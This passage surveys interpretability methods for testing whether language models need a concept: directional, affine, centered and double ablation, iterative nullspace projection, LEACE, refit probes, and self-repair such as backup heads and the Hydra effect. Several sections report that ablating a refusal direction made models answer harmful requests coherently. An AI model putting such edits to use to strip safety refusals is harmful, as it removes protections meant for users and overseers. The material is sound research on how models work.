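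|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | Part of a French opposite, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

Adding the multiple-choice function vector had a large effect, but on the wrong token, so a researcher who tested only that vector and looked only for "sweet" would conclude that adding it does nothing. A negative result is more convincing when the vector comes from prompts in the same format as the test, and when researchers also check what else changed. The concept vectors transferred more consistently, though across the tasks they usually had weaker effects than function vectors in the matching format.

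### When ablation stops a behavior by damaging the model

The disagreement may also come from the ablation, since an edit that damages the model can stop a behavior by leaving the model unable to do much of anything. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports an example in which projecting out a direction at one layer eliminated both the target class and unrelated classes. It also produced very high perplexity, meaning the model had become bad at predicting ordinary text.

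One cause is overlap between the concept direction and a component that all activations share. Suppose every activation extends 100 units along some common direction, and the concept direction has a cosine of 0.1 with it. Ablation then removes about 10 units from every activation, even if the concept accounts for a difference of only 3 units. *Centered Ablation* traces failures of ablation at the last layer to this overlap, and avoids them by first removing the shared component from the concept direction.

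A drop in unrelated abilities is the clearest sign of damage. Genadi and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 3B to resist user objections, which shouldn't affect how often it answers correctly before the user objects. Steering one MLP layer left this initial accuracy at 51.8 percent, but steering four lowered it to 41.5 percent, and the model sometimes produced nonsense. They added vectors, but the same check works for ablation.

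Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, tested the same behavior by ablation, with several safeguards. In Qwen2.5 7B, removing a direction reduced the rate of switching from a right answer to a wrong one by 4.8 percentage points, about a quarter of the original rate. They counted only questions the model answered correctly both with and without the ablation, so a general loss of knowledge could not explain the change. The number of questions this excludes would also be a useful measure of damage. They also found little change in how often the model withdrew its answer without giving another, which a confused model might do more often.

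Their negative control is less convincing. They ablated a direction that had failed their validation test in a smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and found no clear effect. But the estimate was a 2.1-point reduction, with a 95 percent interval from a 5.9-point reduction to a 2.1-point increase. This overlaps considerably with the interval for the main result, which runs from an 8.3-point reduction to a 1.2-point reduction. A random direction in the 7B model would have been a better comparison.

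Random directions are most informative as controls when removing them is as disruptive as removing the concept direction. *Refit the Probe* ablated random directions along which activations varied about as much as they did along the probe's direction. These ablations lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percent of its original value in all 32 settings, so removing that much variation was not harmful in itself. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses a stricter control for addition that would also suit ablation. It matches directions by how much they change the model's output on unrelated prompts. The steering vectors had an average effect of 0.124, while the matched directions had almost none.

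Ablation can also look effective because researchers tested it on the same data they used to compute the directions. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of errors on medical questions, removing three directions cut a classifier's accuracy from 51.4 to 25.8 percent. Adding them had no reliable effect on the model's behavior, so they seemed necessary but not sufficient. But when the researchers tested the directions on data they had not used to compute them, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which means the directions were not necessary even for the classifier.

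## Does projecting out a direction remove the concept?

Projecting out a direction often doesn't remove the concept. The concept may also lie along other directions, where a new probe can detect it as accurately as before. In that case, the model still had access to the concept during the necessity test, so the result is hard to interpret. Removing more directions or choosing the direction differently can solve this problem, but each has drawbacks.

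### Training a new probe after the ablation

In *Refit the Probe*, Yuhang Jiang runs a *refit check* by training a second probe on the ablated activations. If the ablation removed the concept, the new probe should do no better than chance.

Jiang applied it to small four-layer models with 128-dimensional activations. They had five different architectures: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (a newer design that carries a running state from token to token), and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Each architecture learned three tasks:

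- *Parity*: report whether a string of 0s and 1s has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far.
- *S₃*: keep track of the order of three objects while a series of moves rearranges them.
- *Dyck-2*: report how many brackets are currently open in a string with two types of bracket.

On Dyck-2, the transformer's probe had an accuracy of 1.000 before the ablation, and the new probe had the same accuracy after it. On Parity, probe accuracy for Mamba was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. Removing one direction changed probe accuracy by more than 0.02 in only two of the 60 training runs. A probe for several classes uses several directions, and removing all of them did not remove the concept either.

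These tasks are useful because we know the correct verdict in advance. The probe reads the same variable that the model has to give as its answer, so the model certainly needs it. On Parity and S₃, removing the probe's direction reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9 percent. Read as a necessity test, this would suggest that a model can report parity without representing it. On Dyck-2, the same edit reduced accuracy by close to a third, but the new probe was just as accurate there, so the drop did not come from losing the information.

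Jiang illustrates both results with a two-coordinate example. Suppose a model writes a binary variable y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. The probe's direction is then (1, 0), and projecting it out leaves (0, y).

- The original probe now reads 0 on every prompt.
- A new probe reads y from the second coordinate without any errors.
- If the rest of the model uses the first coordinate, its accuracy falls to chance, even though y is still there.
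- If the rest of the model uses the second coordinate, nothing changes, even though the model depends on y completely.

The ablation therefore shows whether the model uses one particular copy of y. It doesn't show whether the model needs y.

The way a researcher computes the direction can also cause a null result. Researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before training a probe, then divide the probe's weights by the same numbers to convert them back. Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the probe gives each a weight of 1. The converted weights are 0.1 and 10, so the direction points almost entirely along the coordinate that hardly varies, and removing it changes very little. Jiang found a direction like this in a pretrained Mamba model on Parity, where the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one.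 Comparing these two variances before the ablation would reveal this problem.

The effect of ablation also depends on the layer. In a 24-layer Mamba model that Jiang fine-tuned on Dyck-2, the probe was most accurate at the last layer, but ablating the direction there reduced the model's accuracy by only 0.7 percent. Ablating it four layers earlier reduced accuracy by 46 percent. A researcher who tested only the last layer would have concluded that the direction was unnecessary.

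### Iterative nullspace projection

One remedy is to keep removing directions until no new probe works. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced this method as *iterative nullspace projection*, or INLP:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project the classifier's direction out of every activation. The results lie in the classifier's *nullspace*, the set of vectors to which its weights respond with zero.
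3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and project out its direction as well.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

In the example with two copies of y, the first round removes (1, 0) and the second removes (0, 1), which leaves (0, 0). *Subspace erasure* means erasing directions in this way until no linear probe can recover the concept.

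Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on gender in word embeddings, which are fixed vectors for words. A linear classifier initially separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly, but its accuracy was 49.3 percent after 35 rounds of INLP. They also compared removing ten learned directions with removing ten chosen by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she". Accuracy fell to 54.4 percent with the learned directions but only to 80.7 percent with the hand-chosen ones, so the hand-chosen directions missed some of the gender information.

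Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP as a necessity test in *Amnesic Probing*. They erased a grammatical property from the last layer of BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. BERT normally did so 94 percent of the time. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

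| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
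| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could predict phrase boundaries quite well, but erasing them did not hurt BERT's performance, so BERT does not seem to use them at this layer. Coarse part of speech clearly matters. We can conclude very little from the result for syntactic relations, because the erasure left only 30 of BERT's 768 activation dimensions, and removing the same number of random directions as the erasure did was almost as destructive.

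Elazar and colleagues also checked whether each erasure had removed other information. They gave the model the correct label for the erased property as an extra input and retrained the part of the model after the edit. If the erasure had removed only that property, accuracy should have recovered. It did for most properties, but for syntactic relations it recovered only to 73.8 percent.

Erasing a concept at one layer doesn't keep it out of later layers. Erasing coarse part of speech at any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes at later layers by only about 6 to 13 points. The later layers apparently rebuilt the property, perhaps from traces that a linear probe cannot read.

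### Erasure with a single projection

INLP needs so many rounds partly because a classifier's direction is a poor one to remove. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that training a linear classifier to predict a concept with any convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, cannot improve on a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class.

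For a concept with two classes, projecting out the difference-in-means vector meets this condition, because the class averages differ by exactly that vector. With two copies of y, the averages are (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the difference is (1, 1), and projecting it out turns both averages into (0, 0). This takes one projection, whereas INLP needed two. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

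Jiang's results therefore don't apply directly to the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, which is a difference in means. At the layer and token where they computed it, removing it should prevent a new linear probe from detecting harmfulness, at least on prompts like the ones they used. But they removed the same vector at every layer, and at other layers the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts may differ in another direction. Fitting new linear probes at those layers after the removal would show whether they can still detect harmfulness.

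Projecting out the difference in means can still change activations more than necessary. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible average change. For two classes, its formula can be written as

h′ = h − d × (w·(h − μ)) / (w·d)

where d is the difference in means, μ is the overall average, and w is d multiplied by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. A standard linear classifier would use w as its direction. LEACE therefore measures the concept much as a probe does, but moves the activation along the difference in means.

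The difference shows up in the example from the first section, where the averages are (8, 4) with the concept and (5, 0) without it. Suppose again that the second coordinate varies widely for unrelated reasons, so that w is close to (1, 0). If the two groups are equally large, μ is (6.5, 2). Now take an activation with the concept and an unusually high second coordinate, (8, 20):

- Directional ablation removes a component of 20.8 and leaves (−4.48, 3.36), so most of the unrelated variation is gone.
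- LEACE subtracts (3, 4) × 1.5/3 = (1.5, 2) and leaves (6.5, 18), so most of the unrelated variation survives.

The choice of removal method can change the layer at which a concept appears to matter most. Belrose and colleagues repeated the amnesic probing experiment in BERT with 18 parts of speech. INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still identify part of speech better than chance. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The damage to word prediction was greatest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

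They also erased part of speech at every layer of larger models. Since an edit at one layer changes the activations at the next, they fitted each layer's erasure after applying the earlier ones. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method, while removing random subspaces had no effect. The older method's loss was higher than the 2.90 of a baseline that predicts from token frequency alone, a strong sign that the method damaged more than part-of-speech information.

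LEACE may have caused such damage too. It left three of the four Pythia models (a family of open research models) worse than the equivalent baseline, with losses of up to 3.57 compared with 2.66. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use word frequencies.

### From null results to large effects

Jiang used INLP to repeat the necessity test on the small models, removing up to 100 of their 128 dimensions. The results are relative drops:

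relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

A drop of 1 means that the model is reduced to guessing. Parity and S₃ give ten combinations of task and architecture, and in nine of them erasure caused a drop of 0.78 to 0.98. Random subspaces with the same number of dimensions caused drops of at most 0.04. The single-direction ablations had therefore missed a large effect. Six of the ten combinations show how the details vary:

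| Task and model | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Drop from erasure | Drop from random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| S₃, transformer | 96 | 0.194 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| S₃, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 | 0.981 | 0.021 |

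Chance is 0.5 for Parity and about 0.167 for S₃. In the LSTM, a new probe could still read parity with 86 percent accuracy after the model had lost nearly all its accuracy. By Jiang's argument, this drop cannot show that the model needed parity, because parity was still present in the model. The two Mamba-2 results are the most convincing, since the new probe was close to chance in both.

The random control is also weaker than it looks, because removing 66 random dimensions out of 128 takes away only about half of any given signal. The remaining half has the same sign, so the model can still use it. The control shows that losing many dimensions isn't harmful by itself, but the erasure may have removed more of the activations' variation than the control did. Jiang matched the amount of variation removed only in the controls for single directions.

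On Dyck-2, the erasure used all 100 directions in every run, and removing 100 random directions was itself very damaging, so Jiang compares the effects of removing 32 instead. This caused a drop of 0.83 in the transformer, against 0.04 for random directions. The results for the two Mamba models were similarly clear. The evidence is weaker for the LSTM, where removing random directions alone caused a drop of 0.28.

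A successful refit check does not prove that the concept is gone. In one Mamba run on Parity, projecting out 23 directions was enough to bring a new probe down to 0.514, but the model's accuracy did not fall at all. The projection was at the last layer, and the answer the model had to give was the parity itself, so the edited activations must still have contained parity in some form that the probe missed.

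Jiang also tested two pretrained models, Pythia 160M and Mamba 130M, after fine-tuning them on the tasks. Their activations have 768 dimensions, and removing 256 brought a new probe down to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. On Parity, the drops were still large, at 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, against less than 0.03 for random subspaces. On Dyck-2, random removal alone caused a drop of 0.42 in Pythia. Jiang treats the erasure results as lower bounds on the damage a complete erasure would do. That seems a reasonable way to estimate the damage, but it doesn't show how much of it comes from losing the concept.

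Patching gave a very different result from single-direction ablation in the same Mamba model. At the second-to-last layer, Jiang copied the activation at the answer token from one input's run into another's, which recovered 97.5 percent of the difference in the model's scores on Parity and 98.4 percent on Dyck-2. Removing the probe's direction had almost no effect on Parity at any layer. The two edits are hardly comparable, however, because patching replaced all 768 dimensions with only one layer left to run, while ablation removed one dimension. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that the site is sufficient but not necessary.

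### Copies that a linear probe cannot read

Nonlinear classifiers can sometimes still detect a concept after linear erasure. In the gender experiment, 35 rounds of INLP reduced the linear classifier to chance accuracy, but a small neural network still identified gender 85.0 percent of the time. Another nonlinear classifier did no better than chance on the same vectors, so failure with one nonlinear classifier doesn't rule out success with another. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, because in the worst case a model could store the concept in something like encrypted form.

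Nonlinear probes beat linear ones by at most 0.75 percentage points at the layers of interest in Jiang's intact models. This suggests that the concept was mostly linearly readable before the edit. A more relevant test of whether the erasure removes the concept would be to train a nonlinear probe afterward, when the easy linear copies are gone.

A simple cutoff can detect a concept even when a component has the same average with and without it. Suppose the component is usually −1 when the concept is present, but is 9 in a tenth of cases. When the concept is absent, it is usually 1, but is −9 in a tenth of cases. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression learns nothing, yet guessing "present" whenever the component is negative is right 90 percent of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks examples and can stay above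 chance after the averages are equal. Checking with more than one kind of probe and more than one measure of accuracy is therefore worthwhile.

The small-model experiments can reveal false nulls but not false positives, because Jiang erased only variables that the model had to report. A fuller test would include variables that a probe can read but the model doesn't use, like the phrase boundaries in BERT. Concepts such as refusal or honesty also lack exact labels, so noisy labels may make a probe for them fail even if the concept is still there.

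### Why zero may be the wrong value

Even complete erasure has to set the component to some value, and zero may be an unnatural one. The table shows where three alternatives to directional ablation move the average activations from the earlier example, where v̂ is (0.6, 0.8).

| Edit | What it does | (8, 4), with the concept, becomes | (5, 0), without it, becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | Sets the component to zero | (3.2, −2.4) | (3.2, −2.4) |
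| Affine ablation | Sets it to its average without the concept | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Centered ablation | Sets it to zero along an adjusted direction | (8, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Double ablation | Reverses its sign | (−1.6, −8.8) | (1.4, −4.8) |

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that zero has no special meaning, because typical activations lie far from the origin. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and their edit adds the constant that directional ablation leaves out:

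h′ = h − v̂(v̂ᵀh) + v̂(v̂ᵀμ₀)

Here μ₀ is the average activation without the concept. In the example, this constant restores the component of 3 that such activations normally have, so (5, 0) does not change.

The refit check cannot distinguish the affine edit from directional ablation. Both give every prompt the same component along v̂, so a new probe learns equally little from that component. The model can still behave very differently under the two edits. Marshall and colleagues found that in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model, directional ablation produced strings of random characters, while the affine edit produced a coherent answer to a harmful request.

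Their full method then adds a multiple α of the difference in means. Ideally, the model would answer every prompt at α = 0 and refuse every prompt at α = 1. In Llama 3 8B, the best values were about −0.5 and 1.5, so the original prompt still had some influence. They suggest that the direction may be wrong or the erasure incomplete. In preliminary tests, replacing the projection with LEACE did not help and often made things worse. Removing more of the linearly readable information therefore does not always improve control over behavior.

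The right reference value also depends on which prompts it comes from. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, ablated attention heads on the indirect object identification task. They replaced a head's output with its average over many prompts with different names, because its output on one other prompt could have inserted the name in that prompt, and that name might then have explained the result.

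*Centered Ablation* still sets the component along the direction to zero, but first removes the direction's overlap with the part that all activations share. At the last layer, ablation changes the model's token scores by a fixed pattern multiplied by the cosine between the activation and the direction. The overlap makes this cosine large even on harmless prompts. In the example, the average activation without the concept lies along (1, 0). Removing that part of (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) after scaling to unit length.

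This edit does not erase the concept, because the averages in the table still differ by 3 in the first coordinate, which a new probe could detect. But after the last layer, the model only applies a normalization that ignores length and converts the result to token scores. Since (8, 0) and (5, 0) point the same way, they produce the same scores. At an earlier layer, the difference in length could still matter, because later layers add their outputs to the stream before that normalization. An edit can therefore fail the refit check and still make the concept unavailable to the rest of the model.

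Centering the ablation can greatly change how necessary a direction appears. Llama 3.2 3B still opened 86 percent of its responses to harmful requests with a refusal after ordinary ablation at the last layer, but only 19 percent after centered ablation. In Gemma 2 9B, half of the responses collapsed into repetition after ordinary ablation, compared with 1 percent after centered ablation. With either method, only about 14 percent of the responses were both coherent and harmful. After centered ablation, the model often skipped the opening refusal but still deflected the request.

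Moving the reference value, as Marshall and colleagues do, was at least as effective at removing refusal at this layer. But in the three models with the most overlap, it changed answers to harmless prompts more often, by 39 to 46 percentage points. Scores for collapsed text also depend on the safety classifier. One classifier judged 1.7 percent of Gemma's repetitive responses harmful, and another judged 98.3 percent of them harmful.

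*Double ablation* subtracts the component twice:

h′ = h − 2v̂(v̂ᵀh)

The component changes sign and keeps its size. In the table, the components of 8 and 3 become −8 and −3, so the two groups are as far apart as before. The edit removes no information, because applying it again would restore the original activations exactly.

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) used this edit to study whether models confuse moral value with other kinds of value. They chose it because ordinary ablation was unreliable in their validation tests. In Qwen2.5 7B, double ablation of a morality direction lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ratings from 0.92 to 0.68. It also raised the correlation between the model's judgments of what objects cost and their real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55.

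Cho and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that moral information had been interfering with the model's other judgments. The direction does affect those judgments, and their control tasks suggest that the effect is fairly specific. But the edit reversed the moral signal instead of removing it. The reversed signal may have canceled moral information that reached the answer by another route, such as another direction or a later layer. In that case, ordinary ablation would not reproduce the improvement. The experiment is therefore closer to steering in the negative direction than to a test of necessity.

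## How do models keep a behavior after part of its mechanism is removed?

When researchers remove one component of a model, later components often change their output and make up for part of the loss. This *self-repair* can make a component look unnecessary even though the intact model relies on it. Researchers disagree about whether the later components become active after the removal or were already counteracting the removed component. Most of their experiments are on attention heads and neurons, and it is less clear how far the results apply to concept directions.

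### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

At each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of information from their residual streams, and adds the result to the current token's stream. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out which of these heads perform indirect object identification. In the earlier example, where John gives someone a drink, the right answer is "Mary". In the last step, three *name-mover heads* attend to "Mary" and raise its *logit*, the score that the model converts into a probability. The usual measure of success is the margin, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

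Gong and colleagues measured an average margin of 2.57 in the intact model. Removing all three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, or 11 percent, because eight *backup heads* made up for most of the loss. The backups' direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. An ordinary necessity test would therefore suggest that the name movers hardly matter. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

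### The Hydra effect

Language models can develop self-repair without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla that had been trained without dropout. Dropout had been an early explanation for backup heads because it might teach a network to keep spares, but this result ruled it out as a general explanation.

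They used 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared two measures of its effect on the logit of the model's top answer:

- The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit, with every other layer's output held fixed.
- The *total effect* is how much the logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt and all later layers are free to respond.

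For most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less damage than its direct effect, although one would expect at least as much because removal also deprives later layers of information. In one example, removing attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

Late MLP layers also compensated for the removal of an attention layer. They normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, but they lowered it less when the removed layer had been raising it. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Attention layers did much of the repair after early removals, but by layer 23 of 32 the MLPs did almost all of it.

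McGrath and colleagues use two toy models to separate these responses. In both, the first component outputs x, which normally equals the input u, and a later component adds f, so the output is y = x + f. Suppose u is 5 and a researcher removes the first component by setting x to 0.

| Toy model | Intact | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure: f is always −x | x = 5, f = −5, y = 0 | x = 0, f = 0, y = 0 |
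| Self-repair: f is 0 unless x has been changed, and then it is u | x = 5, f = 0, y = 5 | x = 0, f = 5, y = 5 |

In both models, removing the first component leaves the output unchanged and raises the later component's contribution by 5. Telling erasure from self-repair therefore requires measuring the intact model, where the later component counteracts the first under erasure but contributes nothing under self-repair.

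### Repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for repair outside such narrow tasks. They removed single heads from several models while the models read ordinary text, including a million tokens from the training data of the open model Pythia 1B. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

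For example, suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Replacing its output brings this contribution to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up for 60 percent of the loss.

When many of the heads in the later layers of these models were removed, the rest of the model compensated, but only partly on average, and the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes this self-repair exceeded the loss, so removing a helpful head made the model predict the right token more strongly. For some heads, the direct effect was almost useless for predicting how much damage removing the head would do. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

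Part of it needs no response from any head or neuron. Before computing logits, a model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything that remains is scaled up:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the original logit is 10, the direct effect changes by −0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2 percent rescaling offsets almost two fifths of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they warn that the figure is imprecise. The ratio also depends on how the head is removed. For one head in Pythia 160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the ratio was above 1 in 91 percent of cases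 when they replaced the head's output with output from other text, and in every case when they set it to zero.

Another part of this compensation resembles the erasure model. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response, the net contribution is 0.3x. Removing the early component also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. A few neurons in the last MLP layer often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama 7B, a single one of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least a tenth of the removed head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. Different neurons did so on different prompts.

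Rushing and Nanda also suggest why backups exist. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first one to do it may leave a signal that the job is done. If that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead. In support of this, the backup heads in GPT-2 small move names on some ordinary text, and they start doing so when given the activations that the name movers normally read. But some basic heads, such as those that continue a repeated sequence, do not seem to have backups, so the idea probably applies only to some tasks.

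### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair happens mainly because later components already counteract the removed component in the intact model, and stop doing so when it is ablated.

Four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classified statements as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons had a large effect on the verdict. Setting these *core* neurons to the values they take on the partner statement removed 53 to 57 percent of the model's preference for the right answer.

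To compare different ways of ablating the core, Ahmad and colleagues place them all on one scale. Suppose an edit sets a neuron to the value v. Let m be the midpoint between its natural values on the two statements, and let Δ be its value on the partner statement minus its value on the current one. The dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value. The same arithmetic works for the component along a concept direction. In the worked example from the first section, that component was 8 on a typical prompt with the concept and 3 on one without it, so the midpoint is 5.5:

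| Value that the edit sets | Dose on the prompt with the concept | Dose on the prompt without it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1 | −1 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 |
| 0, as in directional ablation | −2.2 | +2.2 |

Directional ablation is not neutral here, because it pushes the prompt with the concept well past the value that is normal without it. Replacing a neuron's value with its average over many prompts gives a dose near 0 on average. The dose can still be large for individual pairs, reaching 5.1 in Ahmad and colleagues' data, because Δ is in the denominator and some pairs have nearly equal values. Copying a value from a random prompt gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether that prompt belongs to the same class.

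They then measured how the contributions of later components depend on the dose:

1. Set the core to dose λ on both statements of a pair.
2. Record a later component's activation on the partner statement.
3. Insert that activation on the original statement, with the core still at dose λ, and measure how far the model's preference for the right answer falls.

The fall is the component's contribution, E. It is positive if the component supports the right answer and negative if it works against it. Ahmad and colleagues propose that for doses between −1 and +1,

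E = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the part of the component's contribution that does not depend on the core, and the slope γ measures how strongly the component responds to the core. For a neuron in layer 31 of Mistral 7B, "own" is −0.393 and γ is −0.398. The table compares the line's predictions with measurements, averaged over true and false statements.

| Dose λ | Predicted E | Measured E |
|---|---|---|
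| +1 (intact) | −0.79 | −0.76 |
| −1 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| −3 | +0.80 | +1.16 |
| −5 | +1.60 | +1.62 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.59 |

In the intact model, the neuron reduces support for the right answer, and this effect disappears as the core moves toward the opposite value. The line fits the response well within the natural range. Beyond that range, the response is at first larger than the line predicts and then levels off.

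Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components that read the residual stream after the core has written to it, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were *counterweights*, with a negative slope, and 16 were *relays*, with a positive one. This ratio of counterweights to relays may not be typical, because they chose components whose output weights favor or suppress words such as "true" and "false". A curved response could also have a nonzero slope, so they tested the shape by using the fitted lines to predict results at doses of +½ and −½, which they had left out of the fit. The lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance at those doses, depending on the model.

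The test in GPT-2 small used two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads that could be tested in later layers followed the law, all as counterweights. The largest slope by far, −0.89, belonged to a head that earlier research had found to suppress whatever word the model is about to predict. The largest slope of any backup head was −0.13. Much of the repair in this circuit may therefore come from weaker suppression, and less from backup heads taking over.

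The word "opposition" can mislead, because a component with a negative slope can still contribute positively to the right answer. One counterweight in Mistral has an own contribution of 0.302 and a slope of −0.083, so it contributes 0.219 to the right answer in the intact model. It supports the answer throughout, and more strongly when the core is weaker.

Ordinary ablation also releases less than the larger doses suggest. It sets the core to the same value on both statements, so the two doses are opposite, such as −2.2 and +2.2, and average to zero. An appendix to the paper concludes that such an edit can release a counterweight's opposition but cannot reverse it. On average, the Mistral neuron's contribution would go from −0.79 to its own contribution of −0.39, halving its opposition. Making the neuron support the right answer requires an edit that pushes the two statements in opposite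 directions, as Ahmad and colleagues' edit did.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues start from the other picture, in which a backup is dormant until the primary component fails. Their method, *conditional co-ablation*, first removes a known set of components S and then looks for heads that have become more important. For each head u,

score = (effect of removing u after S is gone) − (effect of removing u from the intact model).

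They measure an effect by how much it changes the logits of all tokens. More exactly, it is the variance of those changes across tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit equally counts as zero, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Some made-up numbers show what the score picks out:

| Head | Effect in the intact model | Effect after S is gone | Score |
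|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Always important | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The usual methods score each head in the intact model by its activation, the output's sensitivity to it, or the effect of removing it alone. A fully dormant backup head can get the same three scores as an irrelevant head. Suppose the final output is the sum of what the heads produce. The primary head outputs x = 1, a backup outputs 0.5 − x if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and an irrelevant head always outputs 0. In the intact model, the backup and the irrelevant head both output 0, removing either one changes nothing, and a small increase in either would raise the final output equally. If the primary head is removed, x becomes 0 and the backup outputs 0.5, so removing the backup as well lowers the final output from 0.5 to 0.

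Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and scored the other 141 heads to identify the backups. The score had an AUC of 0.941, meaning that a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. The best of the usual scores computed on the intact model reached 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the AUC was only about 0.40, so the result depends on removing the name movers in particular. Holding the normalization fixed raised the AUC to 0.983, so rescaling doesn't explain why the backups stood out.

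The gap between 0.941 and 0.665 makes these backups seem harder to detect in the intact model than they are. A method that looks for heads that tend to be active together reached 0.93 without removing anything. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only information about one head at a time. The proof also leaves out the weights, and Ahmad and colleagues found that a component's slope tends to be larger when its input weights line up with the core's output.

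A high rank does not prove that a head repairs the behavior, so Gong and colleagues also ran a *freezing test*. They removed the name movers but held selected heads at the outputs they had in the intact model, which prevented those heads from compensating. If those heads normally repair the behavior, freezing them should lower the margin further. The margin fell by another 0.57 when they froze the eight known backups and by 0.90 when they froze the eight heads with the highest scores. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a large uncertainty of 0.37. Freezing the known backups lowered the margin by only about half of the 1.11 by which their direct contribution had grown, perhaps because other components compensated for them.

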